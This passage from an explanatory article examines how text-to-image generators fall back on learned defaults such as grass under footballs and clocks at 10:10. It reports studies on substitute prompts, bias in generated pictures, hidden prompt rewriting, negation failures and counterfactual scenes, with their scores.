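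Leaving the difficult object out of the prompt for the first few steps works less well than starting with a substitute of the right size, which reserves space for the object. When the prompt "A snowman in a desert" began as only a desert and the snowman was added at step 5, the desert already filled the picture and the snowman came out small. For a football in an unusual place, an orange might reserve the space without adding grass.

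### What the substitutes achieved

Huberman and colleagues tested SAP on three sets of prompts. Whoops! contains 500 prompts that defy common sense, and Whoops-Hard contains 100 especially difficult ones selected from them. For ContraBench, ChatGPT suggested prompts with contextual contradictions, and people chose the 40 in which the contradiction was clear. GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its original prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the average by 20.

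| Prompts | FLUX | FLUX with SAP | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 with SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops! | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Whoops-Hard | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| ContraBench | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

SAP raised FLUX's average on Whoops-Hard from 2.2 to 3.1 on the original scale. A rating of 3 means the main subjects are there but an important attribute or action is missing or wrong, so many of the pictures still had important errors. On simple prompts without a contradiction, the scores were almost the same with SAP (93.1) and without it (93.5).

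GPT-4o both wrote the substitute prompts and graded the pictures, so its ratings could be biased in favour of SAP. They can be checked against a study in which 61 people each compared pairs of pictures for 24 prompts, one picture made with SAP and the other with another method. People preferred SAP to plain FLUX in 81% of cases for fidelity to the prompt and 63% for visual quality. They preferred it to plain Stable Diffusion 3 in 70% of cases for fidelity and 72% for visual quality.

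Poor substitutes caused 63.3% of SAP's failures. For "A man is welding without a mask", replacing the substitute by hand solved the problem. Another 33.3% of the failures came from limits of the generator, which had trouble with, for example, an empty swimming pool and a compass with the wrong letters. The remaining 3.3% came from switching prompts at the wrong time.

### Why the substitutes are evidence

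SAP doesn't change the model's weights, and it usually restores the original prompt within about the first 12 of the 50 steps. If the model can finish a lion doing a handstand once the pose is set, it must already have learned enough about lions and handstands. Its failure with the ordinary prompt therefore starts in the early steps, when the word "lion" steers the image toward the usual poses. Park and colleagues found something similar in small models, which had abilities that ordinary instructions didn't bring out. The SAP result is also stronger evidence of cause than an attention map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the picture changed with it.

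However, besides removing an association, the substitute prompts contain a language model's advice about how the scene should look, which might help at any stage. The timing experiments make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. For "A camping tent is inside a bedroom", the substitute was a pillow fort. When the image model used the full prompt from the first step, the contradiction remained. When it switched to the full prompt only at step 14, the pillow fort was already fixed and only its details changed. Moving the switches by up to one step made no real difference to the Whoops-Hard score, but moving them by up to two lowered it from 62.1 to 58.5.

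Switching between prompts isn't enough by itself either. R2F, an earlier method, alternates between common and rare descriptions without matching them to the stage of image generation. When Huberman and colleagues adapted it to FLUX, it scored 32.8 on Whoops-Hard, below the 44.3 of FLUX alone. SAP reached only 46.5 when GPT-4o didn't have to explain the contradiction before choosing substitutes.

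Won and colleagues obtained similar evidence without changing the prompt. They focused on things that exist only once, such as the Earth or the Mona Lisa, because generators associate these very strongly with one appearance. For "Knitted Mona Lisa", Stable Diffusion 3 drew the usual painting. Won and colleagues suspected that the text encoder weakens unusual attributes as it processes the prompt, so they added some of its early output *c*ₕ back to its final output *c*_f:

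$$\tilde{c} = c_f + \lambda c_h$$

They used this mixture only until the layout had settled, then returned to the normal encoding, and the Mona Lisa came out knitted. The largest improvement was for landmarks made of unusual materials, where an automatic score for agreement with the prompt rose from 0.525 to 0.716. The encoder therefore still held the information about the unusual attribute, and using it in the early steps was enough to change the finished picture.

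### Generators that plan in text or predict tokens

Some newer generators use a language model to expand or plan the prompt before the image network starts. If the language model turns "a football" into "a football on a sunlit pitch", the expanded prompt already implies grass. The association then comes partly from the language model's training text. A plan that names another surface can help, but it may not be enough. The wolf prompt named midday explicitly, and the picture still showed night. If the image network is a diffusion model, a longer prompt still acts on it through the same early steps. The measurements for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 suggest that those steps remain decisive in recent models.

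Other generators build a picture from tokens, each representing a small piece of the image. Masked diffusion models start with every token hidden, and the network fills them in over several rounds. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that guidance in these models rests on the same idealised formula, so the grass calculation applies to them too, with the same reservations.

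The order in which the picture takes shape is less likely to carry over. Removing noise reveals large areas before small ones, but a generator that predicts tokens row by row would finish the top of the picture before it started on the ground. It could still draw grass for "a football", because it predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens already in place. By the time it reached the ball, it might have drawn a stadium roof and floodlights, which would make grass even more likely. A substitute prompt in the first few steps would affect only the top of the picture, so SAP would need a different schedule.

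## What generators add when the prompt leaves it open

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, showed pictures of dumbbells with muscular arms lifting them. Mordvintsev and colleagues made the pictures with an image classifier rather than a generator. They started with random noise and changed it little by little to raise the classifier's score for "dumbbell", while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in natural pictures. The arms presumably helped to raise the score. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

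Image generators also fill in details that the prompt leaves open, using learned defaults such as grass under a football or water under a duck. One picture isn't enough to reveal a default, because any picture of a football needs some setting. Researchers therefore generate many pictures from the same prompt and count what appears in them.

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured how much 12 models vary the details that a prompt leaves open, using 720,000 pictures. A language model suggested what might vary, such as the shape of a cookie, and a second model answered questions about each picture. In one example, 98% of the cookies were round. All the models showed limited variety, and the stronger ones showed less. Rassin and colleagues identify training captions that leave out details as a key reason.

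### What a model does and what it can do

A generator that draws only round cookies may be unable to draw a star-shaped one, or it may draw one only when asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases with two metrics. The Does-It Metric measures how varied a model's pictures are when the prompt leaves a detail open, and the Can-It Metric measures how well the model draws a detail on request.

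A language model turned captions from COCO into plain prompts such as "A table in a living room", then added one detail at a time, as in "A metal table in a living room". The test covers 30 kinds of object and 494 attributes. For each picture, a vision-language model estimates the probability that it shows a metal table, a wooden table and so on through the list. If *s̄*(*a*) is the average probability for attribute *a* over all pictures from prompt *p*, and there are *n* attributes of the same type, the score is

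$$S(p,a) = \bar{s}(a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\bar{s}(b)$$

The Does-It Metric is 1 minus the average absolute value of *S* for plain prompts. The Can-It Metric is the average of *S* for the requested attribute.

Suppose that pictures of "a football" have an average probability of 0.9 for grass and 0.1 each for sand, snow and concrete. Grass scores 0.8 and each of the others about −0.27, so the Does-It Metric is 0.6, compared with 1 if all four surfaces were equally common. If the prompt includes sand, and the probabilities are 0.7 for sand and 0.1 for each of the others, the Can-It Metric is 0.6.

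| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int, an unreleased model | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger models follow requests better but produce less varied images when the prompt leaves a detail open. However, the four models also differ in design and training data, and the largest doesn't have the highest Can-It score. Stronger guidance produced the same trade-off within a single model, Flow-Int. Raising its guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 lowered its Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised its Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315. This loss of variety is larger than the difference between any two models in the table.

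All four models strongly favoured passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds. Some of them drew a military aeroplane, a glass table or a flying bird without trouble when the prompt asked for it, so these defaults didn't come from an inability to draw the alternatives. Teotia and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but had trouble drawing them when asked.

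To find out where defaults come from, they trained a version of Flow-Int on a single known collection and calculated the same scores for its training pictures. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the scores of the generated pictures. Ceramic bowls, for instance, were much more common than wooden ones in both. Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in training but rare in pictures from plain prompts. One possible explanation is that people write "flying" in the caption when a bird is flying but seldom write "perched" when it is perched. The model would then learn that "a bird" without further description is a perched one.

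### Counting whatever turns up

The Does-It Metric can only detect a default if the attribute is on the list. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, describe a method without such a list, called Concept2Concept. An object detector names everything it finds in the generated pictures, and the software counts the names. With *N* prompts and *K* pictures for each, the frequency of a concept *c* is

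$$P(c) = \frac{\text{number of pictures in which the detector finds } c}{N \times K}$$

The software counts pairs of concepts in the same way. It can also divide a pair's frequency by the frequency expected by chance. This ratio is called lift, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI).

In one test, the prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 described a young, middle-aged or old person who was jogging, sprinting or running. The detector found a woman in roughly 60% of the jogging pictures and a man in about 80% of the running pictures, although the two words mean nearly the same. For "a person with a disability", almost every picture showed a wheelchair, even though many disabilities aren't visible. People with "a limb difference" usually wore shorts, and branch-like sticks often appeared with the shorts. Abdel Magid and colleagues think the sticks may be the model's attempt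 at crutches.

These counts depend on the detector's accuracy. Vision-language models reported fire hydrants in street scenes that contained none, and a detector with similar associations might misclassify green carpet under a football as grass. The counts would then overstate how often the generator adds grass by default.

### The colour of a terrifying ocean

Equal shares make little sense for some details. A generator that made forests purple as often as green would score high for variety, but few people would want that. Ruan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead compare generators with people in *ColorConceptBench*. They recruited 168 designers to colour in line drawings of 1,281 concepts and told them to rely on everyday experience rather than their own style. Five designers coloured each drawing. Some concepts are plain objects or scenes, such as an ocean, while others add a visible state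 ("clear ocean") or a mood ("terrifying ocean").

Seven open generators then made pictures of the same concepts. Software sorted the colours of both sets into 71 bins and compared the share in each bin. The correlations between people and models ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, so the models had learned a good deal about which colours people expect. The most common colour fell into the same bin for only 7 to 19% of concepts, but with 71 bins, even similar colours can fall into different ones. The difference between the models' main hue and the designers' is more informative. On a 360-degree colour wheel, it averaged 27 to 42 degrees for plain objects and 43 to 62 degrees for moods.

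Stronger guidance and more parameters did not solve the problem. Sana-1.5, with 4.8 billion parameters, came closer to the designers on most measures than Qwen-Image, with 20 billion. Part of the gap for moods may come from the human data, because five people give only a rough idea of how people in general would colour a terrifying ocean. Photographs are also less useful for moods, because a camera can record the colour of the sea but a mood has no colour to record.

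### Objects that come with a man or a woman

Generators also have defaults for people, and these affect the rest of the picture. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took about 73,000 descriptions of people and made three versions of each, for example with "person", "woman" and "man". Three versions of Stable Diffusion drew all of them, starting from the same noise within each set of three. A detector then listed the objects. With equally many prompts for each gender, the bias score of an object is

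$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{count with men}}{\text{count with men} + \text{count with women}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the object appears equally often whether the prompt names men or women. In one set of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, "baseball team" scored 0.91, meaning the detector found one about ten times as often when the prompt named men. "Family" scored 0.11 and "salad" 0.22. In another set, "football player" scored 0.72.

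Wu and colleagues then separated objects named in the prompt from objects the model had added. The added objects differed significantly with gender in every set of prompts, but in most sets the named objects did not. If a user asks for a guitar, it is about as likely to appear with a man as with a woman, but the surroundings the prompt didn't mention will vary with gender.

Wu and colleagues used attention maps to divide the added objects further. In a picnic scene, a basket overlapped with the map for "picnic", but the grass didn't overlap with the map for any word. They conclude that the model drew objects like this grass from the context of the picture alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because objects in this group also changed when one word in the prompt changed from "man" to "woman". The word may affect them indirectly, through the person or the layout.

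The objects in pictures of a "person" were more like those in pictures of men than those in pictures of women. The difference was small but appeared in every model and every set of prompts, and also in the text encoder's vectors for the three versions of the prompt.

Recent generators still have such defaults. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four of them for a bride beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, without mentioning race, and all four drew a white couple. Across 1,831 prompts, Qwen-Image followed a known stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. These figures overstate how common stereotypes are, because Dai and colleagues chose the prompts from 4,705 candidates on the basis that Qwen-Image's pictures for them leaned towards the stereotype. The pictures leaned that way for about a third of all the candidates.

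### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

Abdel Magid and colleagues found women in about 28% of their generated pictures of people in various professions, whereas women make up 47% of the workers in US labour statistics. The generator may have amplified a bias, or it may have copied one already in its training pictures. As Roos and colleagues point out, a comparison with the real world can't distinguish the two.

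Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore compared Stable Diffusion with the web collection it learned from. They generated pictures for 62 occupations with four simple prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and took 500 training pictures for each occupation whose captions mentioned it. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

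$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

In one example, women make up 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

But unlike the prompts, many training captions contain words such as "female", more often when the gender is unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions didn't state a gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images. Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. The training pictures for "president" include heads of companies and associations, while the generated ones mostly resemble heads of state.

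Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded like the prompts that don't state a gender | 4.35 points |
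| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is partly expected, because when a caption says "female mechanic", the model only has to follow it, which it did 98% of the time. For training captions that don't state a gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from comparing dissimilar texts, but some amplification remained.

The same thing could happen with footballs. In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs, 400 of the 500 footballs are on grass, and 10 of those 400 captions mention the grass. Suppose people name the surface more often when it is unusual, so 60 of the other 100 captions name it. That leaves 430 football pictures whose captions name no surface, and 390 of them, or 91%, show grass. A generator that copied its training data perfectly would draw grass for "a football" 91% of the time, although only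 80% of the footballs in the collection are on grass.

But captions can't explain every case. The digit models of Roos and colleagues exaggerated the usual background under strong guidance, even though training and generation used the same labels. The two explanations are compatible, because a mismatch between prompts and captions can make a default look exaggerated, and guidance can exaggerate it further.

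Newer evidence confirms that the training data matters a great deal. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in an entire collection of web images, using more than 276 million bounding boxes. A linear fit to how often things appeared together in the data predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This doesn't settle the dispute over amplification, because a model that doubled every imbalance would also produce a straight line.

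### Words that the user never sees

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, and users generally can't turn this off or see the rewritten prompt on the website.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger et al., 2026) examines this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, which let developers see the rewritten prompts. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room", then added a country or region and translated each prompt into a language spoken there. They used 31 combinations of place and language.

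They first represented the meaning of each rewritten prompt as a vector. They then measured the distance between the vectors of the prompt for a place and the prompt without one, using the same formula that Bersch and colleagues used for labels. A distance of zero means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

The United States had the lowest average distance in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The systems thus produce similar images whether a prompt names the United States or no country at all. The highest average was 0.47, for Finland in DALL-E 3 with prompts in Finnish. A large distance isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Finland may well look different from one in Texas.

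Urman and colleagues identified the ten added words most distinctive of each place and counted how many of the 280 prompts gained at least one. For Switzerland and the Nordic places, 77 to 96% did. Prompts set in Finland gained snow, pines and birches even when they were about advertising or politics. Prompts set in Egypt gained pyramids and sphinxes, and those set in Mexico gained sombreros and cactuses.

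To test whether image models would draw the same things without these additions, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten ones to two models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They used only English prompts, set in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the models drew some stereotyped items, such as bindis and dhotis, from the original prompts too, and the rewriting added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

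Each image model received the original and rewritten versions of every prompt, so its own associations can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that rewriting causes some of the stereotyped content, although the main test covers one rewriting system and four countries. Changing the image model alone wouldn't remove the snow from images of Finland, because a model that follows the rewritten prompt has to draw it.

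### When is a default a fault?

When a prompt for a football doesn't specify a surface, the most common one is the best guess for a single picture. Suppose that 80% of users have grass in mind and 20% have a wooden floor. A generator that always draws grass gives 80% of them what they imagined. One that draws grass at random in 80% of its pictures, and a wooden floor in the rest, succeeds in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. But over a thousand requests, the generator that always draws grass never produces a wooden floor, even though users had one in mind for about 200 of them.

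A fault of this kind doesn't show in any one picture. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, looked for it by comparing slow generators with faster ones meant to replace them. They used prompts that left the colour of an object open, such as a car, and calculated

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert P_{\text{slow}}(k) - P_{\text{fast}}(k)\rvert$$

where *P*(*k*) is the share of pictures in which the object has colour *k*. TV is the share of pictures that would have to change colour for the two sets to match. After a correction for chance, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 across 14 pairs of models. Each car looked plausible, and the usual measures of picture quality hardly reflected the change.

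Yin and colleagues don't treat the slow model's colours as correct, and no single standard would suit every purpose. A publisher illustrating where people play football might want the real proportions of grass, sand and concrete. For pictures of lawyers or engineers, the real proportions may be the wrong aim if they result from past exclusion.

A generator's defaults matter most when its pictures are used to train another model. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on generated pictures and found that selecting the fast models' pictures to match the slow models' colours raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points. To keep a classifier from relying on grass, someone generating pictures of footballs and basketballs would want grass to appear equally often under both, even though it doesn't in web pictures or in real life.

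## When the prompt asks for an unusual combination

A default does little harm if users can override it. Someone who wants a football on ice can ask for one and specify no visible grass. The model then has to draw a surface that rarely appears with footballs and leave out the one that usually does.

### Iced coke in a tea cup

In 2023, three leading image generators, Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL (a large version of Stable Diffusion), were asked for "a tea cup of iced coke" and drew the drink in a glass. *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the training pictures, where iced coke usually comes in a glass. If a prompt asks for a football on ice, grass could replace the ice in the same way.

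The researchers found 50 difficult pairs by hand, then had the language model GPT-3.5 suggest 499 more, such as a black-necked crane in London. GPT-3.5 also wrote five prompts for each pair. The generators made four pictures per prompt, and people checked all 20 pictures for each pair. For 272 of the pairs, no picture was correct, and the researchers judged that a third thing, not mentioned in the prompt, caused the failure in 173 of these. Because GPT-3.5 was asked for difficult pairs, these figures don't measure how often unusual prompts fail in general.

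Their remedy resembles the substitute prompts of Huberman and colleagues. In the first steps, SDXL gets a prompt with only the object it tends to leave out, here the tea cup, and after that it gets the full prompt. This way, it drew at least one correct picture in 20 for more than half of the 173 pairs. DALL·E 3, which was trained on more detailed captions, did about as well with ordinary prompts. The researchers had picked the pairs because SDXL failed on them, which gave every other model an advantage. But Anole, a generator that predicts tokens, hardly did better than SDXL, so the selection can't explain the whole difference between DALL·E 3 and SDXL.

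Automatic image scores can reflect the same association. *Lost in Translation* reports that two standard scores for how well a picture shows "iced coke" were markedly lower when the drink was in a tea cup, although people could easily see the drink.

### Counting the captions

Another famous failure is "a horse riding an astronaut", which early generators tended to turn into an astronaut riding a horse. The obvious explanation is that the usual arrangement is too common in the training data. Lovering and Pavlick tested this in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023), using Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training captions are public. They searched about 1.3 billion captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball". They then chose 769 combinations that someone could draw, including reversed ones such as "ball, chase, dog", and generated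 one picture of each. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows how much the rating changed when the number of captions grew tenfold, with the frequencies of the individual words held constant.

| Combinations found in the captions | Ten times more captions with the requested one | Ten times more captions with the reverse |
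|---|---|---|
| Only the requested one | +0.31 | – |
| Only the reverse | – | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Both, the requested one more often | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both, the reverse more often | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Examples of the requested combination clearly helped. The model succeeded on 18 of 26 prompts where the requested combination appeared in more than 100 captions and the reverse never appeared. But the reverse significantly hurt results only where it was the rarer of the two. Lovering and Pavlick therefore found no strong evidence that the model fails to draw a horse riding an astronaut because astronauts so often ride horses. The usual role of each word mattered more. A ball, for example, is usually chased, and the more often a word had that passive role in the captions, the worse the model was at drawing it doing the chasing.

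If this carries over from actions to surroundings, a model's success with a football on ice depends more on how many such pictures it has seen than on how many footballs it has seen on grass. Jeong and colleagues found something similar in their controlled tests, where missing combinations did much more harm than rare ones. However, Lovering and Pavlick only observed the counts, so something else about common combinations may make them easier to draw. Also, in a check of 100 captions in which their software had found a combination, 36 didn't contain one.

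### Why "on ice" is easier than "no grass"

In a prompt for a football match, "on ice" specifies what to draw in place of the grass, whereas "no grass" mentions only the grass. People also seldom write captions about what a picture doesn't show.

In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs, 200 captions contain the word "grass". Suppose four of them say "no grass" and belong to pictures without grass, while the other 196 belong to pictures with it. Grass then appears in 98% of the pictures whose captions include "grass", compared with 80% of those whose captions include "football". If a model registered only which words a caption contains, adding "no grass" to the prompt would make grass more likely. To avoid this, the model has to learn from a few examples that "no" reverses the meaning of the next word.

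Telling an image generator to leave something out can make it more likely to appear. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measured how often FLUX-dev left out an unwanted thing, with higher scores meaning more often. The score was 14.38 for the original prompt and only 3.88 when the prompt also said "without" and named the thing. In some cases, the thing appeared only when the prompt ruled it out.

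*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026) compared positive and negated versions of the same request across eleven open generators. The pictures were correct 85.0% of the time when the prompt asked for something like "a red cup", but only 31.3% of the time when it asked for something like "a non-red cup". Most cups aren't red, so a model that ignored the colour would usually pass the second test. The word "red" must therefore often have produced the red cup. Across all the tests, which also covered materials and positions, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden in 41.5% of the failed requirements.

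Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used a much larger set of paired prompts, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. Three automatic checkers estimate how clearly the lamp appears in each picture, and the researchers take the middle estimate *R*. The score is

$$\mathrm{NSI} = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

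A perfect generator would score 1, and one that ignored the difference would score 0. The three open models scored between 0.020 and 0.038, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. These scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because two of the three checkers gave almost the same estimate for both pictures in a pair. But people who looked at pictures from two of the open models saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of those made from negated prompts.

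The wording made a difference, as the scores for the open models show:

| How the prompt excludes something | FLUX.2 klein | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the opposite ("dirty" for "clean") | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| Adds a prefix ("unlit") | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Uses "no" or "not" | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

Naming the opposite worked best in all three models. Part of the difference may come from the checkers, which recognise some things more reliably than others. Still, the result suggests that a user who wants no grass should name another surface.

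Many generators also have a separate field, called the negative prompt, for things the user doesn't want. It usually works through classifier-free guidance, with the unwanted thing in place of the empty prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\text{grass}) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(\text{football on ice}) - \epsilon_\theta(\text{grass})\big]$$

With a guidance scale *w* above 1, a negative prompt of "grass" pushes the picture away from what the model would draw for that word. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that the model doesn't have to interpret the word "no".

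Improving the text encoder helps only if the image network can use the encoder's output, and results have been mixed. *SpaceVLM* (2025) removes the unwanted concept from the vector that CLIP produces for the prompt. With the non-diffusion generator GALIP, this raised accuracy on 107 negated prompts by up to 37% over other methods. But when Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, the image model's overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

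### Worlds with different laws

A football on ice is unusual but possible. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, went further and asked for pictures that contradict the laws of nature or society. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that learns to expect food whenever the farmer comes, until the farmer comes to kill it. Their benchmark has 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. An invented scenario with a football illustrates the levels:

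- **Factual:** a football in a sports hall, under ordinary gravity.
- **Explicit counterfactual:** gravity pulls upwards, so a football in a sports hall rests against the ceiling.
- **Implicit counterfactual:** gravity pulls upwards, and there is a football in a sports hall. The model has to work out where the ball goes.

A vision-language model scores each picture from 0 to 1 on several questions. The main feature, here the position of the ball, has a weight of 12 to 16, the consistency of the rest of the scene 7 to 9, and technical quality 1 to 3. With weights of 14, 8 and 2, a technically flawless picture of a ball lying on the floor would score 2/24, or about 0.08, on each of the two counterfactual prompts. If a model scores below 0.5 on the factual prompt, both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario become zero.

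Lei and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL score the pictures separately. The table gives Gemini's score first and Qwen's second.

| Generator | Factual | Explicit counterfactual | Implicit counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
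| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.50 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.59 |

All 14 generators did worse on counterfactual prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best scores. On the explicit prompts, Gemini scored it 0.09 higher than Qwen did, but Gemini also scored OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 0.08 higher, so there is little sign that it favours a generator from its own company. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons in text before it draws, did clearly better than BAGEL at every level.

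Lei and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge of the world can make it worse at counterfactual pictures, so stronger models aren't always better at them. Their main example is Qwen-Image, which the Qwen judge scored slightly higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts but lower on explicit counterfactual ones. Both differences remained when they averaged five runs.

The full results give this argument little support. With Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2-dev did better than Qwen-Image at both levels. All 14 generators also rank in almost the same order by factual score as by explicit counterfactual score, with only the two weakest changing places. The rule that sets some scores to zero contributes to this agreement, because it penalises models that fail factual prompts. But the best models' scores also fell the least between the factual and the explicit prompts. The four commercial models lost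 0.16 to 0.23, while the open models lost 0.35 to 0.48.

In the first of three further experiments with the ten open models, Lei and colleagues matched each of 113 unusual pairs from Zhao and colleagues' collection with a common pair. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the unusual ones. This suggests that newer models can draw many combinations that the generators of 2023 could not, provided the judge did not make errors such as mistaking a glass for a tea cup.

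The second experiment used simple symbols and rules, such as gravity that pulls to the left. The models did badly even with ordinary rules, scoring from 0.19 to 0.61. Changing the rules made hardly any difference for several of them. FLUX.2-dev, for example, scored 0.53 with ordinary rules and 0.52 with altered ones. Much of the trouble with counterfactual worlds may therefore come from a general weakness in applying rules rather than from learned associations.

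In the third, the researchers replaced the names of things in the explicit counterfactual prompts with descriptions. A description such as "a ball made of black and white panels" might be less strongly associated with grass than the word "football". Scores rose for every model, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, so names seem to cause a small part of the problem.

### Clocks that stay at ten past ten

Clocks make it possible to check exactly whether an image matches the request. Advertisements nearly always show watches at 10:10, and image generators tend to do the same. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for three identical clocks in a row without mentioning a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10.

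He then asked the 20 most current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One prompt gave the times in digits. Another described the hands in words, for example with the minute hand pointing "exactly at the 7". A third added a simple drawing to this description, showing three dials with the hands in the right places. Two AI systems read every clock without being told the requested times. A third system settled most of their disagreements, and Cazzaniga settled the rest. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the right position and the hour hand was within 0.6 hours.

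| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Describing the hands in words was no better than giving the time in digits. In the 18 of 20 models that accepted a drawing, the drawing raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 percentage points compared with digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). In a repeat with 12 of the models on another platform, 54% of pictures were fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The drawing also made some of the clocks plainer, and a plain dial may be easier to draw or to read, so the benefit may not come entirely from the position of the hands.

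In an earlier trial with all 52 models, a few pictures had the requested time printed in digits on the dial or in a date window, while the hands showed 10:10. Drawing the hands at a requested time may be harder than drawing ice, because many captions name ice when it is in the picture, while few describe the angle of a clock's hands.

The results for individual models fit what Teotia and colleagues found: a model's default doesn't show what it can draw on request. Each model drew nine pictures of each kind:

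| Model | Dials at 10:10 when no time was given | Correct with digits | Correct with words | Correct with the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but it always drew the requested time when the prompt gave one in digits. Ideogram 4.5 had only a weak preference for 10:10 but never got all three requested times right from text. So a model must both overcome the association and be able to turn a time into the positions of two hands.

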